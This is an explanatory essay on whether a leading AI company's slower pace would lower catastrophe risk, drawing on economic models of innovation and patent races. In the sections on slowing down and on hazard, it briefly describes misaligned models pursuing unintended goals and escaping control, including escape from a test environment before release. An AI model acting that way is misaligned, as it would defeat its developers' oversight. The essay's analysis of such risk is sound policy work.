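# Would a Dominant AI Company's Slower Pace Reduce Risk?

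## What would it mean for the leading AI company to slow down?

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including those a company has built but not released. A frontier AI company builds systems at or near the frontier. Only a handful of companies do this, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google, which makes Gemini. The leader is the company with the most capable systems.

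In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with him. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, national security specialist Connor Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

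A common rule that binds every frontier company to a limit on pace would avoid this problem. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, is not such a rule. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address how fast anyone develops AI.

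A slowdown that nobody had to order would be convenient, and there is an argument that one could happen. A company that is safely ahead has less to gain from improving its own product, because a better model would partly replace profits the company already earns (economists call this the replacement effect). The leader would therefore slow down, and since its best system is the frontier, the frontier would advance more slowly too.

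For this to lower the risk of catastrophe, three things have to be true:

1. Security makes the leader do less capability research, which is work and computing power spent on making stronger models.
2. The whole frontier slows when the leader does.
3. A slower frontier is a safer one.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The leader might stay secure because it never slows down. It might slow down and be overtaken by a company just behind it, so that the frontier advances at nearly its old speed, led by a possibly less careful company. Or every company might slow down but do nothing useful with the extra months.

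A company with a small lead has little reason to feel secure. It also has little control over the frontier's pace, because a competitor will soon reach the next level anyway. A larger lead gives the company more security and more control. But slowing down shrinks its lead, and as the company becomes less secure, slowing down becomes less attractive.

### What there is to slow

"Slowing down" can mean several things, which are easier to distinguish by looking at how a company uses its computing power. Gan divides it into three uses: serving customers, capability research, and safety research, which is work that makes models of a given capability less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's illustrative full-speed case, a company puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent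 into serving customers.

In Gan's model, a leading company that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power delays progress by only about four months. The model covers the stretch from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months with the research share halved. The delay is short partly because the pace responds weakly to computing power (doubling the pace takes four times as much) and partly because the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes the stock doubles every six months, so after six months a 25 percent share provides as much computing power for research as a 50 percent share did at the start. A leader can therefore do more research every month even as research shrinks as a fraction of its work.

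Holding back a release changes what customers get and when they get it, but it need not affect research. It might even speed research up for a while, because chips that would have served customers are free for other work, although the company also gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. The frontier includes unreleased systems, so a company that trains at full speed and releases nothing has not slowed the frontier.

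*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and separately over whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Anthropic's spokesperson has the stronger point, at least where the worry is loss of control, because a model that can get out of a test environment can do so before it is released.

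A company could also move resources into safety research, but that is separate from slowing capability research. It can take the resources from serving customers, so that safety work grows while capability research continues at the same pace. It can also slow capability research without giving safety research any more chips.

### Complacent and deliberate slowdowns

According to the argument about secure leaders, a leading company that feels safe from competition will do less capability research, without aiming to reduce risk. We can call this a complacent slowdown. Amodei asked for a deliberate slowdown, in which a company does less capability research to reduce risk.

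A slowdown from complacency and one from worry could look alike from the outside for months. Whatever its reason, the company that cut capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power has a quarter of that power to spare. If it slowed because it felt comfortable, it would probably use that quarter to serve paying customers and leave safety research at 5 percent. If it slowed out of worry, it could put the whole quarter into safety research, raising its share to 30 percent. Whether the complacent slowdown does much good depends on how much extra time helps when nobody devotes more resources to using it.

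The two kinds of slowdown also end differently. Martin says the companies speak of pacing rather than pausing because people in the industry think somebody will build the technology sooner or later, and they hope to slow it down enough to get the guardrails right first. A company with that purpose has a reason to keep going slowly until the guardrails are ready, while a complacent leader has a reason to do so only until a rival appears. The complacent leader would then speed up again when the two companies are close together, which is about the worst time for safety.

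Real companies will have mixed motives, and a chief executive who feels no pressure from rivals may find it easier to act on worries about safety. This is probably the most hopeful version of the argument, but the company would still have to choose deliberately to slow down.

### Catastrophe and hazard

Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of human control over it. He takes the danger to be misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and is capable enough to escape their control. People misusing AI, for instance to build bioweapons, is a separate problem. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what every company has at stake, so the leader's own caution does not protect it from an accident at another company.

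The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a month for a year. Twelve months at 1 percent add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the year is

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. It comes out a little under 12 because each month's 1 percent applies only to the cases in which the world has got that far. At low hazards the correction hardly matters. At high ones it matters a lot. Gan's main scenario takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over the 18 months at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and that corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which would make no sense as a probability. (Gan uses the 75 percent as a scenario and does not offer it as an estimate. He runs the model at 25 percent as well.)

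A slowdown reduces the total risk only if it cuts the monthly hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period. Suppose it halves the hazard, from 1 percent a month to 0.5 percent, but doubles the period from one year to two. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 in both cases, so the probability of catastrophe is still 11 percent, spread over two years instead of one.

### Who leads in December 2026

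Anthropic leads the most widely watched public ranking by a small margin. The ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all the companies. It combines nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed a day later with 61 and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

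A three-point lead is small when scores move this quickly. Google's best score on the index was 50 on October 27 and rose eleven points in just over three weeks. Anthropic's lead has also fluctuated. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of any other company, though on an older version of the index whose points are not strictly comparable. The lead was down to one point by late October, and Fable 5.2 brought it back to three.

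The lead can also be measured in time. At the end of October, no model on the index had more than 58 points. Fable 5.2, released in November, was the first to reach 62, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same score by November 17. So OpenAI's model came out less than three weeks after the first public model to score that high.

Which company leads depends on the test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the models that preceded the November releases on the research group Epoch AI's composite index, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Anthropic led 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at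 software engineering. The skill that matters most for the frontier's pace is probably AI research itself, which a composite score mixes with many other skills.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail these companies' models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, which roughly agrees with Raschka's measure. Raschka also finds lags of about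 a few months for earlier flagship releases, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

If its followers do not slow down, a company that wants to keep its lead can delay the frontier only by about the length of that lead. Suppose the nearest follower is three months behind and keeps up its pace. The leader can halt capability research for three months before the follower draws level (this is the catch-up time), or it can run at half speed for six. Either way, the frontier is delayed by three months. If open-weight models were the only competition, the maximum delay would be around three months. With OpenAI and Google closer behind, it looks more like a few weeks.

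All of this concerns public models, though. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and her sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Some results from unreleased models are already public. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude, and OpenAI used an unreleased model of its own to help with hundreds of mathematical proofs. Raschka likewise notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with private models.

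The true lead could therefore be much wider than three points, or a company other than Anthropic could hold it. The companies can't judge this much better than outsiders can. Each knows its own unreleased systems but mostly has to guess at everyone else's, so a leader can't be sure how secure its lead is. Secrecy also makes a slowdown hard to recognise. If a company releases nothing for six months, it may have stopped training, or it may be using its best model in-house to build the next one.

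## Why does a monopolist gain less from innovating?

The idea that a secure company has less reason to do research comes from a few pages of the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow mainly asked whether private companies spend enough on research. He thought they didn't, because research is risky and inventors struggle to charge for everything that others learn from them. Towards the end, he asked whether an invention is worth more to a monopolist or to an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry.

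A monopolist gains less from innovating because the new profit replaces the profit it already earns, so its gain is only the difference between the two. An inventor who starts with nothing gains the whole new profit.

### What Arrow compared

Arrow imagines two industries with the same customers, the same production costs and the same possible invention, which makes each unit cheaper to produce. In the competitive industry, many firms sell at cost and earn only a normal return. The inventor charges them a royalty on every unit they make with the new method. In the other, one firm makes all the sales, and only it can invent.

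He then works out the extra profit from the invention in each case, which is the most anybody would sensibly pay to develop it. To keep the comparison simple, he ignores the risk that others copy the invention without paying, though much of the rest of his paper is about that problem.

Suppose each unit costs 60 to make and demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. A monopolist earns a profit of (100 − Q − 60) × Q, which is highest when it sells 20 units at a price of 80. It earns 20 on each unit, so its profit is 400.

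Suppose an invention cuts the unit cost to 40. The monopolist maximizes its profit by selling 30 units at 70, which earns it 900. It would have earned 400 without the invention, so it gains 500.

In the competitive industry, the firms sell 40 units at 60 before the invention. The inventor can charge them a royalty of just under 20 a unit but no more, because they can always go back to the old method. Forty units at 20 each come to 800, and all of it is gain. (Half a century later, Arrow (2012), in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, remarked that royalties seem to be a minor source of income for innovators, who profit mainly from temporary monopolies. That makes no difference to the sum here. An inventor who made the product itself and sold it at just under 60 would also earn 800.)

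If the invention costs 600 to develop, the outside inventor will go ahead and the monopolist won't. If it costs 300, both will. The monopolist's weaker incentive changes the decision only when the development cost falls between the two gains.

The monopolist ends up with more profit than the outsider, 900 against 800, because it doesn't have to compete with anyone using the old method and can charge 70. To explain why it still gains less from the invention, Chen and Schwartz, in *Product Innovation Incentives*, point to the second half of Arrow's argument. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling less, so a saving of 20 a unit applies to fewer units. It sold 20 units before the invention and sells 30 after it, so it gains between 400 and 600. The outsider's saving applies to all 40 units that a competitive industry sells.

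Society could gain 1,000 from the same invention. If the price fell to 40, customers would buy 60 units. They would save 20 on each of the 40 units they already bought, for a total of 800, and the 20 extra units would be worth 200 more to them than they cost to produce. But the inventor charges as much as it can, so the price stays near 60 and nobody gets that 200.

Arrow concluded that even a competitive industry rewards invention too little, and that a monopoly rewards it less. But he counted only the benefits. If an invention also brought a risk of catastrophe that its owner didn't have to pay for, society's gain would be smaller than 1,000 and could be negative. A weak incentive to invent might then be a good thing.

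### A drastic innovation

Suppose instead that the invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 10. The monopolist now does best by selling 45 units at a price of 55. Its profit is 45 × 45 = 2,025, which is 1,625 more than before the invention.

An outside inventor can also earn 2,025. With the new method, a monopolist's most profitable price is 55. Firms using the old method can't match that because each unit costs them 60, so the inventor can charge 55 without being undercut. Arrow calls an innovation of this size drastic. In this example, any invention that brings the unit cost below 20 is drastic.

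The outsider gains the full 2,025. The monopolist gains 400 less because it gives up its old profit of 400. As Shapiro (2012) puts it in *Competition and Innovation*, the monopolist "will merely replace itself", while a firm from a competitive industry takes over a market in which it used to earn nothing. The economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect.

The table shows how the gains change as the invention gets better. The last column gives what society could gain if the industry started out competitive and the price fell to the new cost.

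| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Outsider's gain | Difference | Outsider's gain ÷ monopolist's | Society's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 19.75 | 1.98 | 40.5 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 300 | 1.60 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 1.33 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 400 | 1.25 | 3,250 |

### Why a bigger prize weakens the effect

As inventions get better, the difference between the outsider's gain and the monopolist's rises to 400, the monopolist's old profit, and then stops, because the monopolist can't replace more profit than it has. The profit from the invention can keep growing, so the ratio of the two gains keeps falling. The outsider gains almost twice as much as the monopolist for a tiny invention, but only a quarter more for the largest one in the table. Arrow proved that both patterns hold in general.

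In the example, an invention that only cuts costs can't raise profit above 2,500, even if it makes production free. But suppose a new product opened up a much larger market and earned its owner 40,000. The monopolist would lose its old profit of 400, so it would gain 39,600, only 1 percent less than an outsider would. Such a small difference is unlikely to change a company's plans much. So the replacement effect should be weakest when the next product is worth far more than the current one, as AI companies hope theirs will be.

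Arrow's comparison is about whether a firm develops an invention at all, but for a slowdown, when the firm develops it matters more. *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital* (Ruble, 2017) extends the argument to a firm that can wait. The cost of developing the idea changes over time, partly at random, and the firm does best to wait until that cost falls to a certain fraction of its expected gain. This fraction is the same for a monopolist and a competitive firm, but the monopolist has less to gain, so it waits for a lower cost and innovates later.

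How much later depends on how quickly the development cost falls. Suppose it halves every year, without any randomness, and starts out too high for either firm. Ruble's rule then gives these delays:

- For the invention that cuts the unit cost to 40, the monopolist is about eight months behind the competitive firm.
- For the one that cuts it to 10, it is a little under four months behind.
- For the 40,000 prize, it is about five days behind.

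If the development cost took two years to halve, each delay would be twice as long, but the last would still be under two weeks. A secure leader pursuing a very large prize would hardly slow down for this reason.

However, Ruble finds that a monopolist can value an idea more than a competitive firm does if the competitive firm's hold on it is even slightly insecure, for instance because its patent will run out or somebody may copy it. This happens when the idea is still very expensive to develop, so that most of its value comes from being able to develop it later. A monopolist behind strong barriers to entry can wait, whereas a competitive firm may lose its advantage before the idea becomes cheap enough to use.

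### Profits before and after the invention

Whinston (2012), in a comment on Shapiro's paper, reconciles Arrow's result with Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 argument that large firms with some market power are responsible for a great deal of innovation. Arrow showed that high profits before an invention make a firm less eager to innovate. Schumpeter was concerned with profits afterwards, which make a firm more eager to innovate when it expects them to be high, because it won't pay for research if competitors will quickly take away whatever it earns.

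In the drastic example, Arrow's point is about the profit of 400 that the monopolist already earns, and Schumpeter's is about the profit of 2,025 after the invention. If imitators could cut the 2,025 to 500, a monopolist would gain only 100 from the invention, and even an outsider would gain only 500.

A dominant company that feels safe today has an existing profit to protect, which is a reason to slow down. But if it also expects to stay safe after its next product, it can count on keeping the rewards, which is a reason to invest. Arrow's comparison leaves out the second reason because he assumes that an outside inventor would keep its rewards just as securely as the monopolist would.

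Arrow's proof is about a cheaper way of making the same product. Gilbert (2006) warns in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, that the proof doesn't carry over directly to new products. One reason is that firms in a competitive market often sell slightly different products and earn some profit on them, so they also have profits to lose. Another is that a monopolist can sell both the old and new products. It might offer the new one at a high price to customers who care most about quality and keep the old one for everybody else. A newcomer with only the new product can't do this.

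A monopolist can have more to gain than a newcomer when the old product stays on sale alongside the new one. In Chen and Schwartz's model, where the two products are imperfect substitutes, a monopolist that would own both has a stronger incentive to introduce the new product than a newcomer does if, and only if, the new product is better. This makes Arrow's argument harder to apply to AI, where companies usually release new models because they are better. Gilbert shows that the newcomer again has more to gain, as Arrow argued, if the new product makes the old one obsolete. The monopolist then gets nothing from keeping the old product on sale, and it still has more existing profit to replace than the newcomer does.

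### The missing rival

Arrow's most important assumption for the question of AI is that, in the monopoly case, "only the monopoly itself can invent". If the monopolist doesn't invent, nobody else can, so it keeps its 400.

In some real cases, no rival is waiting to enter the market with the same innovation. A Minneapolis Fed article on Arrow's argument gives the example of a monopolist deciding internally whether to adopt a new supply system.

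Arrow does not count a firm as a monopolist if it has a market to itself only for the time being, because of an earlier innovation, and other firms remain free to enter with innovations of their own. He regards this as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". On this definition, a company that leads only because its latest product is the best is not a monopolist, however large its profits.

A rival matters so much because it changes what the leader earns by doing nothing. Suppose another firm will certainly develop the drastic invention if the leader doesn't. The leader will then lose its old profit whatever it does. By inventing first, it gets 2,025 instead of zero, which is the same gain an outsider would make. If the chance of a rival developing the invention is 50 percent, the leader earns an average of 200 by doing nothing, so it gains 1,825 by inventing.

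*The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) similarly argues that, in standard growth models where new products keep displacing old ones, enough competition in research means the leader's own research doesn't change how soon its product becomes obsolete. A rational leader then has no reason to do less research to protect that product.

So the replacement effect depends on how safe the leader is from rivals, and it weakens as rivals become more likely to innovate. When the innovation is not drastic, a threatened monopolist may even gain more from innovating than its challenger would, which is the basis of preemption (innovating to stop a rival from doing so first).

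### Hicks's quiet life

An older explanation is that a monopolist might make less effort because its managers are comfortable. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". The replacement effect doesn't depend on laziness. Arrow's monopolist turns down research because it correctly calculates that the research would not pay.

Hicks observed that a monopolist can often produce somewhat more or less than its most profitable output without losing much profit. In the example, the monopolist with a unit cost of 60 makes its highest profit, 400, by selling 20 units. If it sells 18 or 22 instead, an error of 10 percent, its profit falls by only 1 percent, to 396. Hicks thought that monopolists often found extra effort especially unpleasant and would rather give up a little profit than work hard to avoid losing it.

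He was writing about output, not research, but the same reasoning could apply to small inventions, such as the one in the table that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 59 and raises the monopolist's profit by about 5 percent. A manager seems less likely to pass up a gain of 1,625, four times the company's present profit, for a quiet life.

In *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (1962), Alchian and Kessel point out that Hicks's conclusion doesn't follow from the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. If a monopoly's managers waste its opportunities, somebody who could run it more profitably has a reason to buy it. A lack of competition for customers therefore shouldn't protect bad managers for long if investors can freely buy and sell the company.

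Alchian and Kessel's own explanation for slack is that monopolies often can't keep all the profit they could make. For example, a regulator may limit what a water company earns. Once the company reaches the limit, its managers give up nothing by spending more on large offices, shorter hours and pleasant colleagues. Alchian and Kessel think a large unregulated company may behave the same way if it fears that high profits would provoke the government.

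Farrell (2001), in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, offers another explanation. Owners find it hard to tell whether poor results come from bad luck or lazy managers. In a competitive industry, they can compare their managers with those of similar firms and reward them for doing better. A monopoly's owners have no similar firms to use for comparison.

There is some evidence of slack. Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, tested the quiet life idea on American commercial banks and found that banks in more concentrated markets controlled their costs less well. They did not test whether those banks innovated less.

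The replacement effect would make a leading AI company cut only research that would replace its existing profits. It gives the company no reason to neglect a product for an entirely new market, and the company's owners would approve of the cuts. Slack from complacent managers, however, could show up anywhere in the company, including in its security and safety testing, so a leader that slowed down for this reason might also be careless.

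## When does the threat of a rival make the leader push harder?

Once an entrant can develop the same innovation, a leader can't protect its old profit by doing nothing, as Arrow's monopolist could.

In the main economic models, a leader threatened by an entrant usually tries harder than it would alone, unless it is so far ahead that the entrant gives up. Economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether the leader also tries harder than the entrant, but that matters less for the pace of progress.

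### Bidding for the same innovation

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) treats the contest as an auction. The leader and an entrant bid for the same innovation, and each knows exactly what it is worth. The higher bidder gets a patent and pays the most the other would have paid. A bid stands for research spending, since a firm willing to spend more can finish sooner.

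Suppose the leader and an entrant bid for the invention that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 40, with demand still P = 100 − Q. If the leader wins, it earns 900. If it loses, the entrant can charge just under the leader's cost of 60, and the leader earns nothing. So the leader will bid up to 900. The entrant would earn 800, like Arrow's outside inventor, so it will bid up to 800. The leader wins, pays 800 and keeps 100.

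Without a rival, the leader would gain only 500 from this invention. Now that the alternative is displacement, the leader would lose its old profit of 400 either way, so it no longer subtracts that profit from the gain. The leader would be better off if the invention were impossible, since it would earn 400 instead of 100, but it doesn't have that choice.

The leader outbids the entrant because winning would let it sell without competition. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) quotes Gilbert and Newbery's general condition for this kind of preemption: the monopolist spends more if entry would reduce the two firms' total profits below what they could earn by acting as one.

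The extra motive disappears for the drastic invention, which cuts the cost to 10. Either firm would earn the full monopoly profit of 2,025 with the invention, so both bid that much. They tie, and the winner has no profit left after paying.

In Vickers's *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), the leader preempts a potential entrant by innovating just before the entrant could profitably do so. The threat of entry therefore determines when the leader innovates, even though the entrant never enters the market. An outsider who saw a dominant firm innovating quickly without competitors might wrongly conclude that it was doing so by choice.

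The leader might even buy a patent it will never use. Suppose the new technology also costs 60 a unit and the firms compete by choosing quantities, which leaves both with some profit. If the entrant enters, each firm earns about 178. The leader loses 222 from entry while the entrant gains only 178, so the leader buys the patent and shelves it.

But the entrant needs only one such technology to enter, so the leader has to buy them all. If there are two, the leader must pay 178 for each, or 356 in total, to protect 222. Vickers shows that under these assumptions preemption is unprofitable whenever there is more than one patent to buy. Fiercer competition after entry makes the leader willing to buy more patents, because it would lose more if the entrant got in.

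Delbono and Lambertini add another exception. The entrant can win if the two products differ enough and a single firm would find it expensive to make both. Gilbert and Newbery had assumed that the leader could make the new product as cheaply as the entrant.

### When success is uncertain

In the auction, the firm willing to spend the most is certain to win. Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed instead that spending more on research only raises a firm's chance of finishing soon. She found that for a drastic innovation, the entrant invests more than the leader and is more likely to win.

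Let x be the leader's success rate and y the entrant's. A rate of 0.5 a year means a firm researching alone would take two years on average to succeed. Research at rate x costs c(x) a year, and each increase in the rate costs more than the last. The winner gets a monopoly worth V, the loser gets nothing, and the interest rate is r. Until one of them succeeds, the leader earns its old profit of 400 a year.

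The leader's position at the start of the race is then worth

(400 + xV − c(x)) / (x + y + r).

The top line is what the leader can expect per year while the race lasts: its old profit, plus its expected gain from winning the prize, minus its research costs. Dividing by x + y + r accounts for the interest rate and for the race ending when either firm succeeds. The formula for the value of the entrant's position is the same, except that x and y are swapped and the 400 is left out.

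Vickers gives a short proof of the result:

1. Each firm raises its success rate until the cost of a little more equals the gain from winning. That gain is V minus the value of the firm's present position, which it gives up when the race ends. (Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives exactly this.)
2. So the firm with the more valuable position has less to gain from winning, and does less research.
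3. Suppose the leader did at least as much research as the entrant. It could always copy the entrant's rate, and would then have the same chance of winning plus 400 a year. The entrant, meanwhile, would face a rival that was trying at least as hard as itself. The leader's position would therefore be worth more.
4. By step 2, the leader would then do less research than the entrant, which contradicts step 3. So the entrant must do more.

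A leader that slows down slightly can expect to collect its old profit for slightly longer, while the entrant has no old profit to prolong. If several equally placed entrants join the race, each does more research than the leader, so among five firms the leader's chance of winning is below one in five.

The proof doesn't say how big the difference is. To get an idea, suppose the interest rate is 10 percent, so that a profit of 2,025 a year is worth 20,250, and research costs 15,000 times the square of the success rate. (This cost is made up for illustration.) Solving Reinganum's model for three of the inventions from Arrow's example gives these success rates per year:

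| Unit cost after the invention | Leader with no rival | Leader facing an entrant | Entrant | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 61% |
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.193 | 0.199 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 49% |

For the drastic invention, the leader does less research than the entrant, as Reinganum proved, but only about 2 percent less. The leader's success rate is still nearly double what it would be without a rival. With both firms trying, the average wait for the invention falls from about four years to 13 months. So Reinganum's result is a poor reason to expect a threatened leader to be slow.

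The result can reverse when the innovation is not drastic. The leader still has a reason to wait, but it also gains more from winning than the entrant does, because winning lets it avoid competition. For the tiny improvement to 59, this extra gain outweighs the reason to wait, and the leader tries harder. For the cut to 40, the two incentives nearly cancel out. If research cost a third as much, the leader would try slightly harder there too, at 0.58 against 0.57, because the race would last only about ten months on average and the leader would have less existing profit to collect by going slowly.

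Gilbert and Newbery replied that Reinganum had changed the timing of the firms' choices as well as the certainty of success. They had assumed that the leader could commit to a level of research before the entrant chose, while her firms choose at the same time. They also built an example with no uncertainty about research in which the firms choose simultaneously and the entrant is more likely to win. Reinganum (1984) objected that the entrant could just as well move first, since the leader may not know that the entrant exists until the entrant has invested.

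Vickers thinks both sides are partly right. Uncertainty gives the leader a reason to prolong its old profits, but the order of moves also matters a great deal. Etro finds in *Innovation by Leaders* that a leader that can commit first invests more than any outsider, as long as others are free to enter. A company that could convincingly promise to outspend everyone might therefore stay ahead, but it would have to actually spend the money.

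### Could the firms make a deal instead?

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the auction leaves out the entrant's option to sell the patent to the leader after winning it.

In the earlier example of the cut from 60 to 40, the entrant would earn 800 by competing, but the patent is worth 900 to the leader, so both gain from a sale at, say, 850. If the leader loses the race, it can still buy the patent at that price and keep its monopoly, so winning saves it 850. Winning is also worth 850 to the entrant, which would receive that price. Neither has the stronger motive, so whichever is better at research wins. Salant concluded that an inefficient leader would never preempt a more efficient entrant.

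Gilbert and Newbery answered that firms able to bargain over a patent should also be able to bargain over research inputs. The leader could then buy the entrant's better inputs before the race and still preempt. A less efficient leader would also preempt if selling the patent cost more, in legal and other expenses, than the leader's disadvantage in research.

Vickers mostly sides with them. He doubts that competition authorities would allow a sale that restored a monopoly, and he expects an experienced leader to be at least as good at research as a newcomer in many industries. He mentions oil producers trying to develop nuclear energy as a likely exception. But he points out that buying up a better rival is futile if there are many others like it.

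Salant's objection bears more on which firm innovates than on how strong the incentive is. In the example, each firm would still pay up to 850 for an invention that was worth only 500 to a leader without rivals. Which firm spends the money makes little difference to the pace of progress.

Other kinds of deal can affect the pace. In *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra 2019), a follower whose product infringes the leader's patent must compensate the leader for its lost profit. The follower then bears the cost of replacing the old product, much as the leader would. If patents give strong enough protection against later inventions, followers invest less than the leader throughout the life of its patent. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* gives conditions under which selling technology to a dominant firm leads to more small innovations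 but fewer radical ones. Small firms are better off when they can sell their technology, so they have less to gain from displacing the leader.

### When followers give up

In Reinganum's model, neither firm can have a head start in the research itself, because a firm that has worked for five years without success is no closer to it than a firm that began yesterday. Real research usually builds on earlier work, so one firm can be ahead, and a follower may decide that chasing it is pointless.

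Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that any head start, even a single day, can be enough to deter a rival from racing. The result assumes that firms become more likely to succeed as they gain experience, that they all gain it at the same speed, and that the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stayed in until the end.

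Early on, both firms lose money. As they gain experience, the leader is the first to reach a point where it expects to profit from staying in even if the follower does too. From then on the leader won't leave, so the follower, which still expects a loss, will have to. Because the follower can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime and drops out at once, even though luck might have let it finish first.

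Both conditions matter. If the prize were large enough to support both firms, the follower could stay in and hope to win. If the follower could overtake the leader in experience, which is called leapfrogging, it would no longer know that it must be the one to leave. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways leapfrogging can restore the race.

A follower can overtake the leader when research happens in stages. Suppose a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the final product. A follower may get lucky, make that discovery first and move to the next stage. The former leader, rather than the follower, may then drop out.

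The other is secrecy. Suppose firms learn about each other's progress only at the end of each period, and can take one step per period, or two at more than double the cost. A follower one step behind can secretly take two steps and draw level before the leader reacts. A follower two or more steps behind can't, so it drops out, and the leader continues at one step per period, as a monopolist would.

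Suppose the prize is 100, taking one step costs 10, and sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, costs 25. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would sprint and force a tie, worth half the prize to each. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, with the leader sprinting half the time and the follower 30 percent of the time.

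A leader one step ahead often pushes hard even though its follower usually isn't trying to catch up. With a lead of two steps, it could relax. The lead it needs shrinks when firms can observe each other more often, and any lead is enough when they can observe each other continuously, so secrecy makes a leader work harder to feel safe.

In his thesis, Vickers describes a race without secrecy or luck that he studied with Christopher Harris. Two firms take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. If a firm is near enough to finish in one move it can afford, it does. A firm slightly further back knows that its rival will finish first, so it stops. Harris and Vickers work backwards from the finish in this way to show that, from almost any starting position, one firm gives up immediately and the other proceeds exactly as it would without a rival.

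Being closer to the finish helps put a firm "far enough ahead", and so does valuing the prize more, being better at research or being more patient. For example, suppose that doubling the speed of research costs four times as much, and that the firms differ only in their distance from the finish and in what they would earn from the cut to 40. The leader values winning at 900 and the entrant at 800. In the limit of very short turns, the entrant gives up even if the leader is up to 6 percent further from the finish.

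Harris and Vickers also looked at a leader that gains nothing from the new technology and only wants to keep the entrant from getting it. In that case, the race can stop completely. The entrant does no research because it knows the leader would overtake it if it tried, so the leader doesn't need to do any either. This is the best case for a complacent slowdown, but it depends on the leader seeing the challenge in time and on the new technology being no better than the old. If the technology is better, the leader may want it for its own sake and finish developing it, though at its own pace.

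### How quickly does a leader relax?

When luck affects the race, a follower rarely gives up all at once. In Vickers's tug-of-war model, a firm wins by getting a certain number of research stages ahead. A leader one stage ahead does as much research as when the firms were level. It does half that much when two stages ahead and an eighth when three ahead. The follower slows down sooner, doing half as much as when the firms were level if it is one stage behind and an eighth as much if it is two behind.

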